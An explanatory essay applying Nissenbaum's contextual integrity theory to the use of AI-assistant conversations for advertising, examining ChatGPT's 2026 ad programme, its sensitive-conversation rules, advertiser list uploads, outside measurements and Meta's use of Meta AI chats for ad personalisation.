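# Contextual integrity and the use of personal AI assistant conversations for advertising

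## Contextual integrity and how a conversation becomes an advertising signal

Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, defines privacy as the flow of information in line with the norms of the social setting in which people shared it. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist, but not to sell that information to a marketing company. AI assistants are a new case for the theory. People tell them about illness, debt, grief and family trouble, and some of the companies that run them also sell advertising and can use what people say to choose the ads.

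Suppose a user tells an assistant late at night that she lost her job last week and cannot sleep, and asks what she should do. She has stated two facts about herself, but a reader could also guess that she is short of money or soon will be, that she is anxious, and perhaps that she has nobody awake to talk to.

### From message to advertisement

Software first sorts the message by topic, such as "employment" or "sleep". It may then infer a trait or circumstance that the user did not state, such as financial strain. It may also store the topic or the inference as a memory, a short note that the assistant uses in later chats so it doesn't have to ask again whether she is working. These steps are useful apart from advertising because an assistant that remembers its user can give better answers. The conversation becomes an advertising signal when the topic, inference or memory passes to the ad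 selection system. This software matches and ranks ads for a user, and is distinct from the model that writes the answers.

From there, the process can work much like ordinary web advertising, which *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes from start to finish. An advertiser registers a campaign with an advertising network by supplying some ads and describing the audience it wants, which in the paper's example is busy people looking for a convenient meal. When somebody opens a page that has room for ads, the website sends the network a request with data about the page and an identifier for the visitor. The network runs a targeting model and an auction among advertisers, then delivers the winning ad. If the visitor later buys the product, the network credits the sale to an ad she saw, often the most recent one, and eventually reports the total credits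 to the advertiser.

Advertisers can also use the report to decide whom to target next. In the example, a meal company ran one ad showing a family with children and another without them. The first did better, so the company could conclude that parents were a promising audience and aim its next campaign at them. An assistant company that sells its own ads can act as both the website and the network, and the "data about the page" is then whatever the user has typed. A lender, a maker of sleeping tablets and a recruitment site could all bid to show an ad to the same sleepless user, and each could learn afterwards how well its ad had performed.

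Much depends on where the signal comes from. Current-chat targeting chooses an ad using the conversation now on screen. The industry calls this contextual advertising, a term unrelated to Nissenbaum's theory. Profile-based targeting chooses an ad using stored information about the person, including past chats and memories. On the web, contextual advertising has the better reputation. Hogan and colleagues observe that contextual ads can in the worst case have the same problems as behavioural ads, but that people strongly prefer them and that they probably give good enough privacy.

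That conclusion is somewhat weaker for chats. An article about insomnia is the publisher's text and is the same for every reader, so an ad beside it relies on a guess that people who read such articles sleep badly. In a chat, the user herself says that she sleeps badly. Targeting ads based on the current chat can therefore draw on very sensitive facts, even without any history.

Companies and lawmakers can limit the practice with two kinds of rules that are easy to confuse. A placement rule limits which conversations an ad may appear beside, while a use rule limits which information may influence the choice of any ad, wherever it appears. If a company only keeps ads out of conversations about mental health, the user sees no ad beside her message. But when she asks for a cheap soup recipe the next evening, she could see an offer for a payday loan that the ad system selected using its memory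 of the earlier conversation. The company would still have followed its placement rule. Under a use rule that covered job loss and health, an ad might appear beside the original message, perhaps for running shoes. Many people would find that ad tasteless, but nothing she wrote could have helped to select it.

### Norms, parameters and the test for a new flow

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where older theories of privacy offered little protection because the information was already on view. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different social goods are distributed by different principles. She proposed that each setting has norms of appropriateness, which determine what kind of information belongs there, and norms of distribution,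 which determine who may pass it to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates norms of appropriateness with medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* (excerpted at length by Internet2, an American university networking consortium) uses a single, fuller notion, the informational norm. She argues that privacy is a right to live in a world that mostly meets our expectations about where information goes, rather than a right to control information or to keep others from having it. By "context" she means a structured social setting, such as health care, education or the family, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) regretted having put too little stress on the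 purposes, which she now thinks define a setting.

An informational norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the credit report is the type of information, and the transmission principle is "with the applicant's signed waiver". Other transmission principles are "in confidence", "as the law requires", "in return for payment" and "if you tell me the same about yourself". Consent is one of many transmission principles, and in her view it is a mistake to treat it as the only one, as theories that equate privacy with control do.

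A description of an information flow that leaves out a parameter is ambiguous and often misleading. Street cameras, for example, change the transmission principle, because people on the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever watches the screen. Defenders of the cameras leave this out when they say that passers-by could see the same people anyway. Nissenbaum has also come close to accepting a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add. She had in mind company takeovers, where the buyer acquires data it could not have obtained directly.

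How information is used matters at least as much for an assistant, because the adviser and the seller of advertising may be the same firm. In Nissenbaum's five parameters, senders and recipients are always actors in a role, so a company acting as adviser and the same company acting as a seller of advertising count as different recipients. This partly answers the objection that the information never left the firm. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) concludes that companies should partition their data by social setting rather than by corporate ownership.

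In the 2010 book's procedure for testing a new practice, the analyst first describes the practice as a set of flows, identifies the setting, the actors and the transmission principles, and compares these with existing norms. A departure from those norms is a prima facie violation, which creates a presumption against the practice that good reasons can overturn. The analyst then looks for such reasons at three levels.

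The first level of analysis covers interests, including who gains, who loses, and how power shifts between them. The second adds ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of thought, so it matters who bears the harms as well as how large they are. At the third level, the analyst asks how the flow of information affects the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum's standard example is medical records. Employers and drug marketers would benefit from seeing them, and an analyst who considered only interests might decide that this benefit outweighs the patient's embarrassment. But patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and that of the people around them. The third level can also count against the individual, as when doctors report certain infectious diseases to the authorities whatever the patient prefers, because doing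 so serves health.

The 2019 paper extends the analysis to conclusions that a company draws from data it already holds. In the best-known case, the American retailer Target inferred from purchases that certain customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the common corporate reasoning that a company that legitimately holds shopping records is also entitled to what it concludes from them. She argues that whether an inference is sound has no bearing on whether the resulting flow is proper. Norms about vitamins and toiletries do not automatically cover pregnancy, so the new flow needs its own evaluation.

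She also suggests, speculatively, that machine learning can group people by their vulnerability to some treatment without forming any concept a person could name. An ad system might find that messages like the one about the lost job tend to precede clicks on loan offers, and rank ads accordingly. Because it could do this without recording a label such as "in financial distress", a rule that forbade only such labels would not prevent it.

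### Three flows of the same words

The user typed her message once. Depending on what the company does with it, the words can enter into three different flows.

| | For advice | For an ad now | For ads later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The company that runs the assistant | The same company, from stored records |
| Recipient | The assistant, as adviser | The ad selection system, as seller of ad space | The ad selection system, in any later session |
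| Type of information | Her account of losing a job and not sleeping | A topic, or an inference such as money worries | A lasting trait, such as "unemployed" |
| Transmission principle | Only to answer my question | In return for advertising revenue | Kept for reuse until somebody deletes it |
| Use (the proposed sixth parameter) | Writing an answer | Choosing one ad | Choosing any number of ads |

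The flow of information for advice raises little difficulty. The assumption that the user means "only to answer my question" is modest, since hardly anybody types such a message hoping to see offers. She gets advice when no counsellor is working, and so do people who could never afford one. The flow serves the purpose for which she wrote. It is new, because earlier advisers were not a company's software, but novelty alone does not make it wrong.

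When the company passes the topic on to choose an ad for the same screen, the only part of the information flow that stays the same is its subject, the user. This is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, so the next question is whether anything justifies it. The company earns money, the advertiser finds a likely customer, and the user may keep a free service and may even see something useful. But the ad reaches her when she is tired and frightened. Hogan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which advertisers used mental health data to target vulnerable people, so the worry has some basis, and it concerns fairness and autonomy as much as her money.

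The best defence of this flow appeals to the purpose of the setting. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Diamantis imagines Google arguing that it shares search histories only to put people in touch with relevant experts, and thinks the sharing might then be acceptable under the theory. An assistant company could likewise say that an ad for a decent job-search service gives the user the help she asked for. But advertisers bid to show her their ads, and Hogan and colleagues describe targeting algorithms as built to maximise the industry's profit, not to serve the viewer. The winning ad may be helpful, or it may be for an expensive loan. If the company admitted only ads that some competent person had judged to be in the user's interest, the transmission principle would be different and the flow should be reassessed.

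Storing her conversation to target later ads is worse, because a remark made at a bad moment becomes a lasting attribute in her profile. She may find work within a month but keep seeing offers for the unemployed, and when an odd ad appears beside a recipe, she cannot trace it to what she wrote that night. In 2019, Nissenbaum briefly tested targeted advertising based on profiles of this kind. Nissenbaum found that the profiles serve advertising networks while arguably harming the people they describe, that studies had shown discrimination by gender and race, and that growing evidence linked the practice to a loss of trust in online commerce. She also worries about invented marketing categories such as "rural everlasting", which data brokers apply to older, less educated rural people with little wealth. These categories may determine who sees a discount.

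The most serious harm is to candour. If people come to believe that an assistant stores their troubles for advertisers, some will ask about poor sleep without mentioning that they have lost their job, and they will get worse advice. The same argument is made about patients and doctors. For assistants it is still a prediction, but surveys and experiments could establish how many people would hold back. The same objection applies to ads based on the current chat, though it is weaker if the company keeps nothing after the chat ends.

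### Which setting does an assistant belong to?

The argument so far assumes that the user was confiding in an adviser, which a company could contest. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that, until recently, developers built each system for a particular application and could design its privacy safeguards to match. A general-purpose model can correct someone's grammar and then give the same person medical or legal guidance. Even the single message about the lost job doesn't fit one setting, because Zimmer's rule for medicine, which allows sharing the condition but not the salary, would cover only half of it.

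People can choose whichever comparison for an AI assistant gives the answer they want. Comparing it to a doctor implies that it owes the user strict confidence, while comparing it to a friend implies discretion on looser terms. The comparison most favourable to the company is the search engine, where people have seen ads matched to their queries for more than twenty years.

Nissenbaum's reply is to look at the function of an activity rather than the device used for it. She argued in the 2011 essay that the internet is not a setting of its own, because people bank, worship, study and flirt there, and the norms of those activities still apply. Where an online activity has no obvious precedent, she recommends looking for an older one with the same purpose. She likens a search engine to a library catalogue, because people use both for research, and so applies the librarian's norm of strict confidentiality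 and prompt deletion of records. In 2015 she gave the further example of email, which carries messages from many settings at once. Google overlooked this and provoked outrage when it tried to build a social network, Google Buzz, on top of its email service. On this view, the setting depends on the conversation and not on the assistant, so the message about the lost job is a request for counsel, while a question about a spreadsheet an hour later belongs to work.

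Diamantis finds the theory much too loose to decide a lawsuit. He complains that its advocates take the setting as given, treating it as a fact that people on Google are researchers, when opposing lawyers would call them customers.

The objection is serious, but more so for some flows than for others. Doctors, friends and librarians may not keep a file on a person's troubles for the benefit of advertisers, so the choice among these analogies hardly affects the verdict on profiles. Only the comparison with a search engine could support a different verdict, and the norms for search engines were themselves unsettled. In 2011 Google still said it kept identifiable search records separate from the records in its user profiles, but Nissenbaum noted that it could drop this commitment at any moment. The choice of analogy matters much more for an ad chosen from the current chat. Someone who sincerely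 sees the assistant as a better search box will find such an ad ordinary, and the theory provides no quick way to prove that person wrong. At most, one can use it to look more closely at what people do with assistants, such as describing their sleepless nights, which is not much like entering a search query.

### The pull of existing norms

Contextual integrity starts from existing norms, so it tends to favour established practice. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum called the theory "inherently conservative" as it stood before she added the evaluative stage. She argues that an entrenched norm usually represents a compromise that many interests have reached over time, and so deserves the benefit of the doubt until a new one proves morally better. Critics reply that norms become entrenched because they suit the powerful. Her 2019 response is little more than a hope that honest evaluation will expose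 bad conventions as readily as it vindicates good ones. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, doubts that this is enough when a technology raises new kinds of moral problems.

Diamantis fears the same conservatism for the opposite reason. He argues that abusive data practices that survive a court challenge can become accepted as normal, and that the theory then has few tools for dislodging them. This could happen with advertising in chats. Hardly any settled norm governs it yet, but after ten years of such ads, a company could claim the presumption in favor of existing norms and ask critics to prove that a change would be better.

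Nissenbaum has a partial answer. She rejects the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's claim that his company had changed privacy norms by changing how information flowed, because that reasoning would make anything a platform does legitimate. A practice can also be lawful and still violate someone's privacy. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), which argues that much research on language models borrows the theory's vocabulary without its substance, gives the example of photographing a stranger on a train. In 2019 Nissenbaum relaxed the procedure so that an analyst who can find no earlier practice to compare may map the flow and go straight to the three levels.

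With that last change, the test no longer favours the status quo, so its result depends entirely on how values are weighed. Diamantis objects that the theory doesn't rank values such as freedom, efficiency, security and wealth, or say whether a setting's purposes outweigh general values. He counts Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, among several earlier critics who found the theory's results indeterminate. He is right that the theory has no scale for weighing values, but some comparisons don't need one. A stored profile puts the user at greater risk than an ad based on the current chat, gives the company more power over her and discourages candour more. It is therefore worse under almost any weighting, unless the extra revenue is large and given great weight.

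### Does free access count as a gain?

Advertising pays for services that many people could not otherwise afford. A user who has just lost her wages has more reason than most to value a free assistant. Online publishers made a similar case to the US Department of Commerce in 2011, when their trade association described targeted advertising as a subsidy for good journalism and other content. A fair analysis of the interests involved has to count this as a gain.

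Nissenbaum argues that funding a service through advertising does not mean the norms of the market should govern it. In the 2011 essay she notes, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that private schools and hospitals charge fees, yet we still hold them to the standards of education and medicine. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, themselves once wrote that the goals of an advertising business do not always correspond to good search. Nissenbaum adds in 2015 that if a firm's business model defined the setting, a telephone company could scan calls for its customers' commercial interests. American law lets telephone companies intercept calls only for narrow purposes, such as providing the service and protecting their property. She calls this a brilliant compromise, because laxer rules might discourage people from talking about intimate or political matters on the telephone.

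Free access counts in favour of using a message about a lost job for advertising only if the service could not stay free without it. A company could instead show ads that ignore the conversation, or ads that match a chat about recipes but not the one about the lost job. Whether these alternatives would bring in enough money is a factual question, and the companies hold most of the figures. Even if they would not, there is a problem of fairness. Where paying subscribers see no ads, the free service depends on disclosures from people who could not, or would not, pay to keep theirs out of advertising, and someone who lost her job last week is likely to be one of them.

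## ChatGPT's advertisements and its list of sensitive conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It showed them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on its more expensive plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI argued that ads would support access to ChatGPT by helping pay for the computing that free and cheap plans need. It also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations.

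In late March OpenAI announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended ads to image generation in October, and puts ChatGPT's audience at one billion people a month. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to minors, and people on the Free plan can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages.

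### How OpenAI picks an ad

An advertiser supplies a title, a short description, an image and a web page the ad links to, and sets the most it will pay. It can also write "context hints", plain-language descriptions of the conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI explains in the advertiser version of *Ads in ChatGPT* that hints guide the matching but don't work like exact keywords and guarantee nothing.

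Hints can help an ad reach people who are not shopping. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes a case in which an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, appeared below ChatGPT's answer to the question "How can I build muscle?" The answer discussed protein, though the question did not mention food.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the same ads for the same question twice, once with hints for one of the ads and once without. In each of five datasets, hints raised that ad by an average of between 0.56 and 1.16 places and increased its chance of ranking first by between 5 and 14 percentage points. The researchers used their own ranking programs rather than OpenAI's and gave hints to only one advertiser at a time, so the gains on ChatGPT could be quite different.

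For privacy, the content of the hints matters more than their strength. OpenAI advises advertisers to describe who may want the product and when. The hints in the study covered customers' circumstances and the problems a product could relieve. A lender could presumably write "people between jobs" in a hint. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describes a review of each ad's title, text, images and landing page, but does not mention the hints.

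When several ads are eligible, OpenAI runs what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, but it gives no formula. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up. In a made-up example, a meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, for a result of 2.4, and a lender bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, for a result of 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays $2.50. If the system also used the fact that the user is short of money, and raised the lender's relevance to 0.6, the lender would win with 3.0 and pay $4, earning OpenAI an extra $1.50 on the click.

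The information OpenAI can use to choose an ad depends on the user's settings. With personalisation off, it uses the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's earlier behaviour towards ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. It can then also use personalised answers in the current chat. For example, if ChatGPT has a stored memory that a user is unemployed and suggests an especially cheap soup, OpenAI can use ChatGPT's remark about her budget to help choose the ad.

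ChatGPT targets ads using both the current chat and a profile of the user, though not everywhere. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version in which OpenAI asks people to opt in to personalised ads and, until they do, chooses ads using the current topic, general location and device type.

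### Lists of people that advertisers upload

Cox's publication, the news site 404 Media, learned how the targeting works by buying two ads, which OpenAI ran. In both, the site warned that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. Its context hints described people asking about privacy, including the privacy of ChatGPT itself.

Cox reported in October 2026 that an advertiser can also upload a list of people it wants to reach, identified by email address, telephone number or Android advertising ID, a code unique to each phone. OpenAI checks the list against its own accounts, and the advertiser can then target ads at the people who match. The advertiser can upload email addresses and telephone numbers as plain text or in hashed form, scrambled by a one-way function so that two companies can find the entries they share without exchanging the originals. Cox asked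 whether OpenAI hashes the plain-text lists it receives, as he says Meta does, but did not get a direct answer.

OpenAI replied that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself trigger an ad. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list or adjust its bids for the people on it. In the fuller reply given in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI also says that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. Cox describes the threshold as 25,000 entries on the list, which is less strict than OpenAI's version because many entries will match no account. Advertisers can use shorter lists only to exclude people from seeing an ad.

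The floor prevents an advertiser from singling out one person or a small group, which fits OpenAI's pledge at launch to guard against narrow targeting. It does much less to prevent targeting based on a sensitive trait that everyone on a list shares. For example, a supplement company could upload the addresses of 40,000 customers who bought an insomnia remedy. The file could contain only addresses, but the company would know what the customers had bought and could write its ad accordingly. In terms of contextual integrity, this flow of information is separate from anything the user typed. The sender is a shop she once bought from, the recipient is OpenAI, and she may not know that the two are in contact.

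Users would have trouble learning this from OpenAI. On its help page about ads, OpenAI says they use "information that stays within ChatGPT", which does not describe a list that comes from outside ChatGPT. It mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" on the same page but does not explain them. Such matching may also become more common. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relays a report by The Information that LiveRamp, a company that matches customer records between businesses, is expanding its work with OpenAI to let advertisers target their customers in ChatGPT.

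### Conversations that carry no ads

OpenAI's placement policy keeps ads away from "brand-unsafe" material that could embarrass an advertiser, such as hate speech, weapons, gambling and political campaigning. It also keeps them out of "sensitive user contexts", where the concern is for the person writing. In the version of 20 November 2026, OpenAI gives three groups of examples:

- emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment to it or letting it displace human support;
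- mental and personal health conversations, meaning a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person;
- personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, a serious health condition, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship.

The list is broad and covers conversations about people other than the user, so a mother who asks about her son's depression should see no ad.

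When a conversation includes one of these subjects, OpenAI decides whether it is eligible for advertisements by considering what the chat is about, whether the sensitive subject is central to it, and whether somebody discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference "does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". Presenting the subject as fiction or education does not automatically make the chat eligible, presumably because people sometimes describe their own crisis as a friend's or as a story.

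Allowing ads in chats that mention a sensitive topic only in passing makes sense if the aim is to avoid ads that feel intrusive. Someone planning a birthday dinner may mention that a guest is recovering from heart surgery, and few people would mind a grocery ad beside the menu. If OpenAI blocked ads in every chat that mentioned illness, loss or debt, it would give up advertising in many ordinary commercial conversations and spare few people distress.

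The allowance works badly as a limit on information. A man who asks for help choosing a sofa may add that his wife has just left him. That aside is as revealing as a long conversation about the marriage would be, but because the chat is mostly about sofas, it may be eligible for ads. The ad system considers the context of the whole conversation, and OpenAI describes no step that removes the aside first.

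Applying the policy to the message from the woman who lost her job and cannot sleep requires considerable judgement, because OpenAI's examples mention neither unemployment nor insomnia. Her message is probably close enough to serious financial hardship, or to mental distress, for OpenAI to withhold ads. If she wrote more calmly and asked only for a sleep routine while between jobs, it would be less clear whether OpenAI would withhold them. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a language model could draw this line across the billions of highly personal questions people submit every day.

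### How the rules changed after the launch

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It published its first full ad policy, version 1.0, in March 2026. A month later, in version 1.1, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice. It still blocked ads in sensitive conversations, but no longer excluded a conversation just because its subject was regulated.

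OpenAI has revised the policy six more times since. In May it explained how it reviews ads (1.2), and in July it added rules for advertisers and clarified the health and financial categories (1.3). In August it clarified its position on housing and job listings (1.4) and noted that it permits ads for legal services in the United States (1.5). In September it spelled out its right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position (1.6), and in November it described the placement rules in more detail (1.7).

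OpenAI has changed the wording that users see to match. It now promises on its help page not to show ads near "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics", having dropped the word "regulated" and changed "health" to "personal health". OpenAI had said at launch that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so the change did not break a promise. But anyone who relied on the February announcement would now be wrong about where ads can appear.

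There is a reasonable case for the change, because a ban on whole subjects also covers questions that reveal little that needs protection, such as how vaccines work or how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable one. But people often ask general questions for personal reasons. Few people who ask how bankruptcy works are merely curious, and someone who asks about the early symptoms of multiple sclerosis may have noticed one. The question is then a proxy for the person's circumstances. Under the present policy, a user who writes "I think I have this" has a better claim to protection than one who is too guarded to say so.

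OpenAI also allowed more kinds of businesses to advertise. It approves health and financial advertisers case by case, normally only in the United States, though it can make exceptions for financial services elsewhere.

| | OpenAI may approve | OpenAI bars |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Health insurers; hospitals and urgent care; dentists; eye care; medical tests and diagnostic products; medical devices, wearables and apps for consumers; food supplements; cosmetic procedures that are minimally invasive; campaigns that raise awareness of a disease without arguing for a policy | Unsafe or unapproved products; unsupported treatment claims; experimental therapies; invasive or high-risk procedures; sexual health services; products that prey on body image, distress or vulnerable conditions |
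| Finance | Deposit accounts; credit cards; insurance; car loans and leasing; mortgages; investing and brokerage; personal loans; payment services; financial planning; credit monitoring | Credit repair; debt settlement; debt assistance; alternative investments such as bullion |

The bans on ads for debt settlement and credit repair are clearly meant to protect desperate people from the exploitative firms that both trades attract. Yet under OpenAI's rules as a whole, a personal lender could win approval to advertise on ChatGPT to the woman who lost her job, while a debt-assistance service could not. An employer could not advertise a particular vacancy to her, because OpenAI accepts job platforms but not individual listings. Government bodies may not advertise either, even to give information about public services, which would seem to rule out an unemployment office. This weakens the argument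 that ads serve the purpose for which she wrote, because she might see an ad for a job site or a budgeting app but not for several of the organisations best placed to help her.

### Can a sensitive chat shape a later ad?

OpenAI's policy restricts where ads can appear, but it leaves open what information may influence an ad shown elsewhere. Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT on Monday about his father's death. Grief is on OpenAI's list, so he sees no ad in that conversation. On Thursday he asks how to prune an apple tree. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can use his past chats and memories to choose an ad for that conversation. If Monday's chat is among them, he could see a life insurance ad because his father died.

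OpenAI does not say in its ad policies or on its help pages whether it uses sensitive conversations to personalise ads. It says that it uses "select signals" from a person's wider use of ChatGPT. These may exclude health and grief, but OpenAI does not explain how it selects them. It also assures users that advertisers never receive sensitive information about health or politics. That assurance covers only what OpenAI shares, so OpenAI could still use the father's death to choose an ad without telling the insurer about it.

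The privacy policy does not settle the matter. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, the only signals OpenAI names for personalisation are the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier interactions with ads. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to privacy policies, recorded in September 2026 that OpenAI had added users' ads history and interests to the data it collects. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists personalising ads among the company's purposes, to the extent the feature is available to the user.

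OpenAI offers a partial barrier for health information, a separate area called ChatGPT Health. Its *Health privacy policy* states that a person's main account will not access memories created only there, so an ad system that relied on the main account's memories could not reach them. This resembles Nissenbaum's recommendation that companies partition data by social setting. But many people will describe an illness in the ordinary chat window, where the partition does not help them, and it was not built for conversations about grief or debt.

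OpenAI could close much of the gap with tools it already has. Its software must already recognise a sensitive conversation to withhold ads from it, and the company could use the same result to keep that conversation out of personalisation. Passing references to sensitive matters would still get through, since the software looks for conversations in which the sensitive matter is central. Mistakes in personalisation would also be harder to notice than mistakes in placement. A user can see and report an ad beside a message about a death, but nobody outside the company can see that the death influenced an ad beside a question about apple trees. Advertisers and users complain about what they can see, which may help to explain why OpenAI has a detailed policy on where ads appear but no published rule on which conversations can be used to personalise them.

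The problem does not arise on plans without ads, which include Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. OpenAI has no ad to choose on these plans, so it need not decide which griefs are serious enough to protect or whether a passing remark counts. However, subscriptions have to replace the money that ads would have brought in, and the absence of ads does not by itself restrict what else a company may do with stored conversations.

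### What outsiders have measured

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first empirical study of the programme, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent Americans of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and used 335 prompts to generate 127,801 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that retail and information companies accounted for roughly 57% of the ads, and that ChatGPT kept them clearly separate from its answers.

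Their main finding was that accounts representing poorer people were more likely to receive ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an ad fell by about 2% (an odds ratio of 0.98). If the pattern holds across the income range, this effect compounds, so an extra $10,000 lowers the odds by about 18% and an extra $50,000 by nearly two thirds. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

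The researchers could not say what caused the difference, so the result does not show that OpenAI or its advertisers target poor people. Advertisers might have targeted certain places, the ad system might have assigned different values to different audiences, or the simulated users' conversations might have differed in ways that attracted ads. The accounts were modelled on neighbourhood demographics, so "income" here means the typical income of an area rather than one person's wages. The study also describes an early stage of a programme that has since changed. It still bears on fairness, because people who cannot pay for an ad-free plan already see ads, and the study suggests that this burden may also fall unevenly among them.

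Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools, ran about 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. It found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. This rate is not comparable to the much lower one in the simulated-account study, because SE Ranking's figure covers only commercial queries.

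A count like SE Ranking's cannot show that OpenAI broke its own rules. OpenAI has allowed ads beside many questions about health and money since April, and its policy has specified which health and financial businesses may buy them since July. An ad beside a request to compare dental insurance plans is therefore expected. To find a violation, a researcher would need conversations in which someone discloses a real hardship as the main subject, and would have to check whether an ad appeared.

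Simulated accounts could also help show whether sensitive chats influence later ads, a question OpenAI leaves open. Researchers could have one group of accounts discuss a bereavement or unpaid debts and a matched group discuss gardening, then have both ask ChatGPT the same everyday questions for several weeks and compare the ads. With enough accounts, a consistent difference would be good evidence of such influence. Finding no difference would prove less, because the system might need a longer history, or no advertiser interested in bereaved or indebted people might have been bidding.

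## Meta's use of AI chats to personalise advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, openly uses what people tell its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads they later see elsewhere. OpenAI leaves unclear whether it does the same. On 1 October, in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use text and voice exchanges with its AI features to personalise ads and other content, such as posts and short videos. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month.

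The assistant is part of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the Ray-Ban Display smart glasses, as Roytburg (2025) noted in Fortune. Meta says it will use a person's WhatsApp chats with Meta AI to personalise her other accounts only if she has added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, its tool for linking accounts. Meta also said that its treatment of encrypted conversations would stay the same, so the change concerned messages to the assistant rather than private messages between friends.

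Meta introduced the change in what it called "most regions". It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch, but hoped to include everyone soon. People in the regions it covered could adjust their ad preferences, but could not opt out of having their AI chats used for personalisation, as techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising* reports.

### What Meta collects and how long it keeps it

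The version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 16 December lists interactions with Meta's AI among the information the company may use to personalise ads. These interactions include the user's prompts, the assistant's responses, the actions the user asks for and her feedback. Naidu (2025) compared this version with the previous one in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

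Meta also collects what users tell the assistant about other people. If a man asks Meta AI how to help his sister through a divorce, she is the subject of the information but not its sender, and she could not have prevented the flow by avoiding Meta AI herself. Meta would still have to connect his message to her account before it could affect the ads she sees, which would be difficult if he wrote only "my sister".

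Voice conversations can include more than the user meant to share. In a notice for its Quest headsets, Meta says that it transcribes speech and counts accidental activations and background sound as part of a voice conversation.

Meta sets no general time limit on storing information. It decides case by case, keeping information for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal duties or protect its own or others' interests. Users can ask for deletion, but this can take up to 90 days, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), a Japanese news report on a government review of Meta and three other companies. Where a company lets people refuse some advertising uses of their information, refusing does not delete the information.

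The policy also lets Meta use AI interactions to measure ads for advertisers and, through Meta Audience Network, to choose ads shown in other companies' apps. Naidu found that Meta had meanwhile removed the policy's details about what information determines which ads people see.

### From a hiking question to another app

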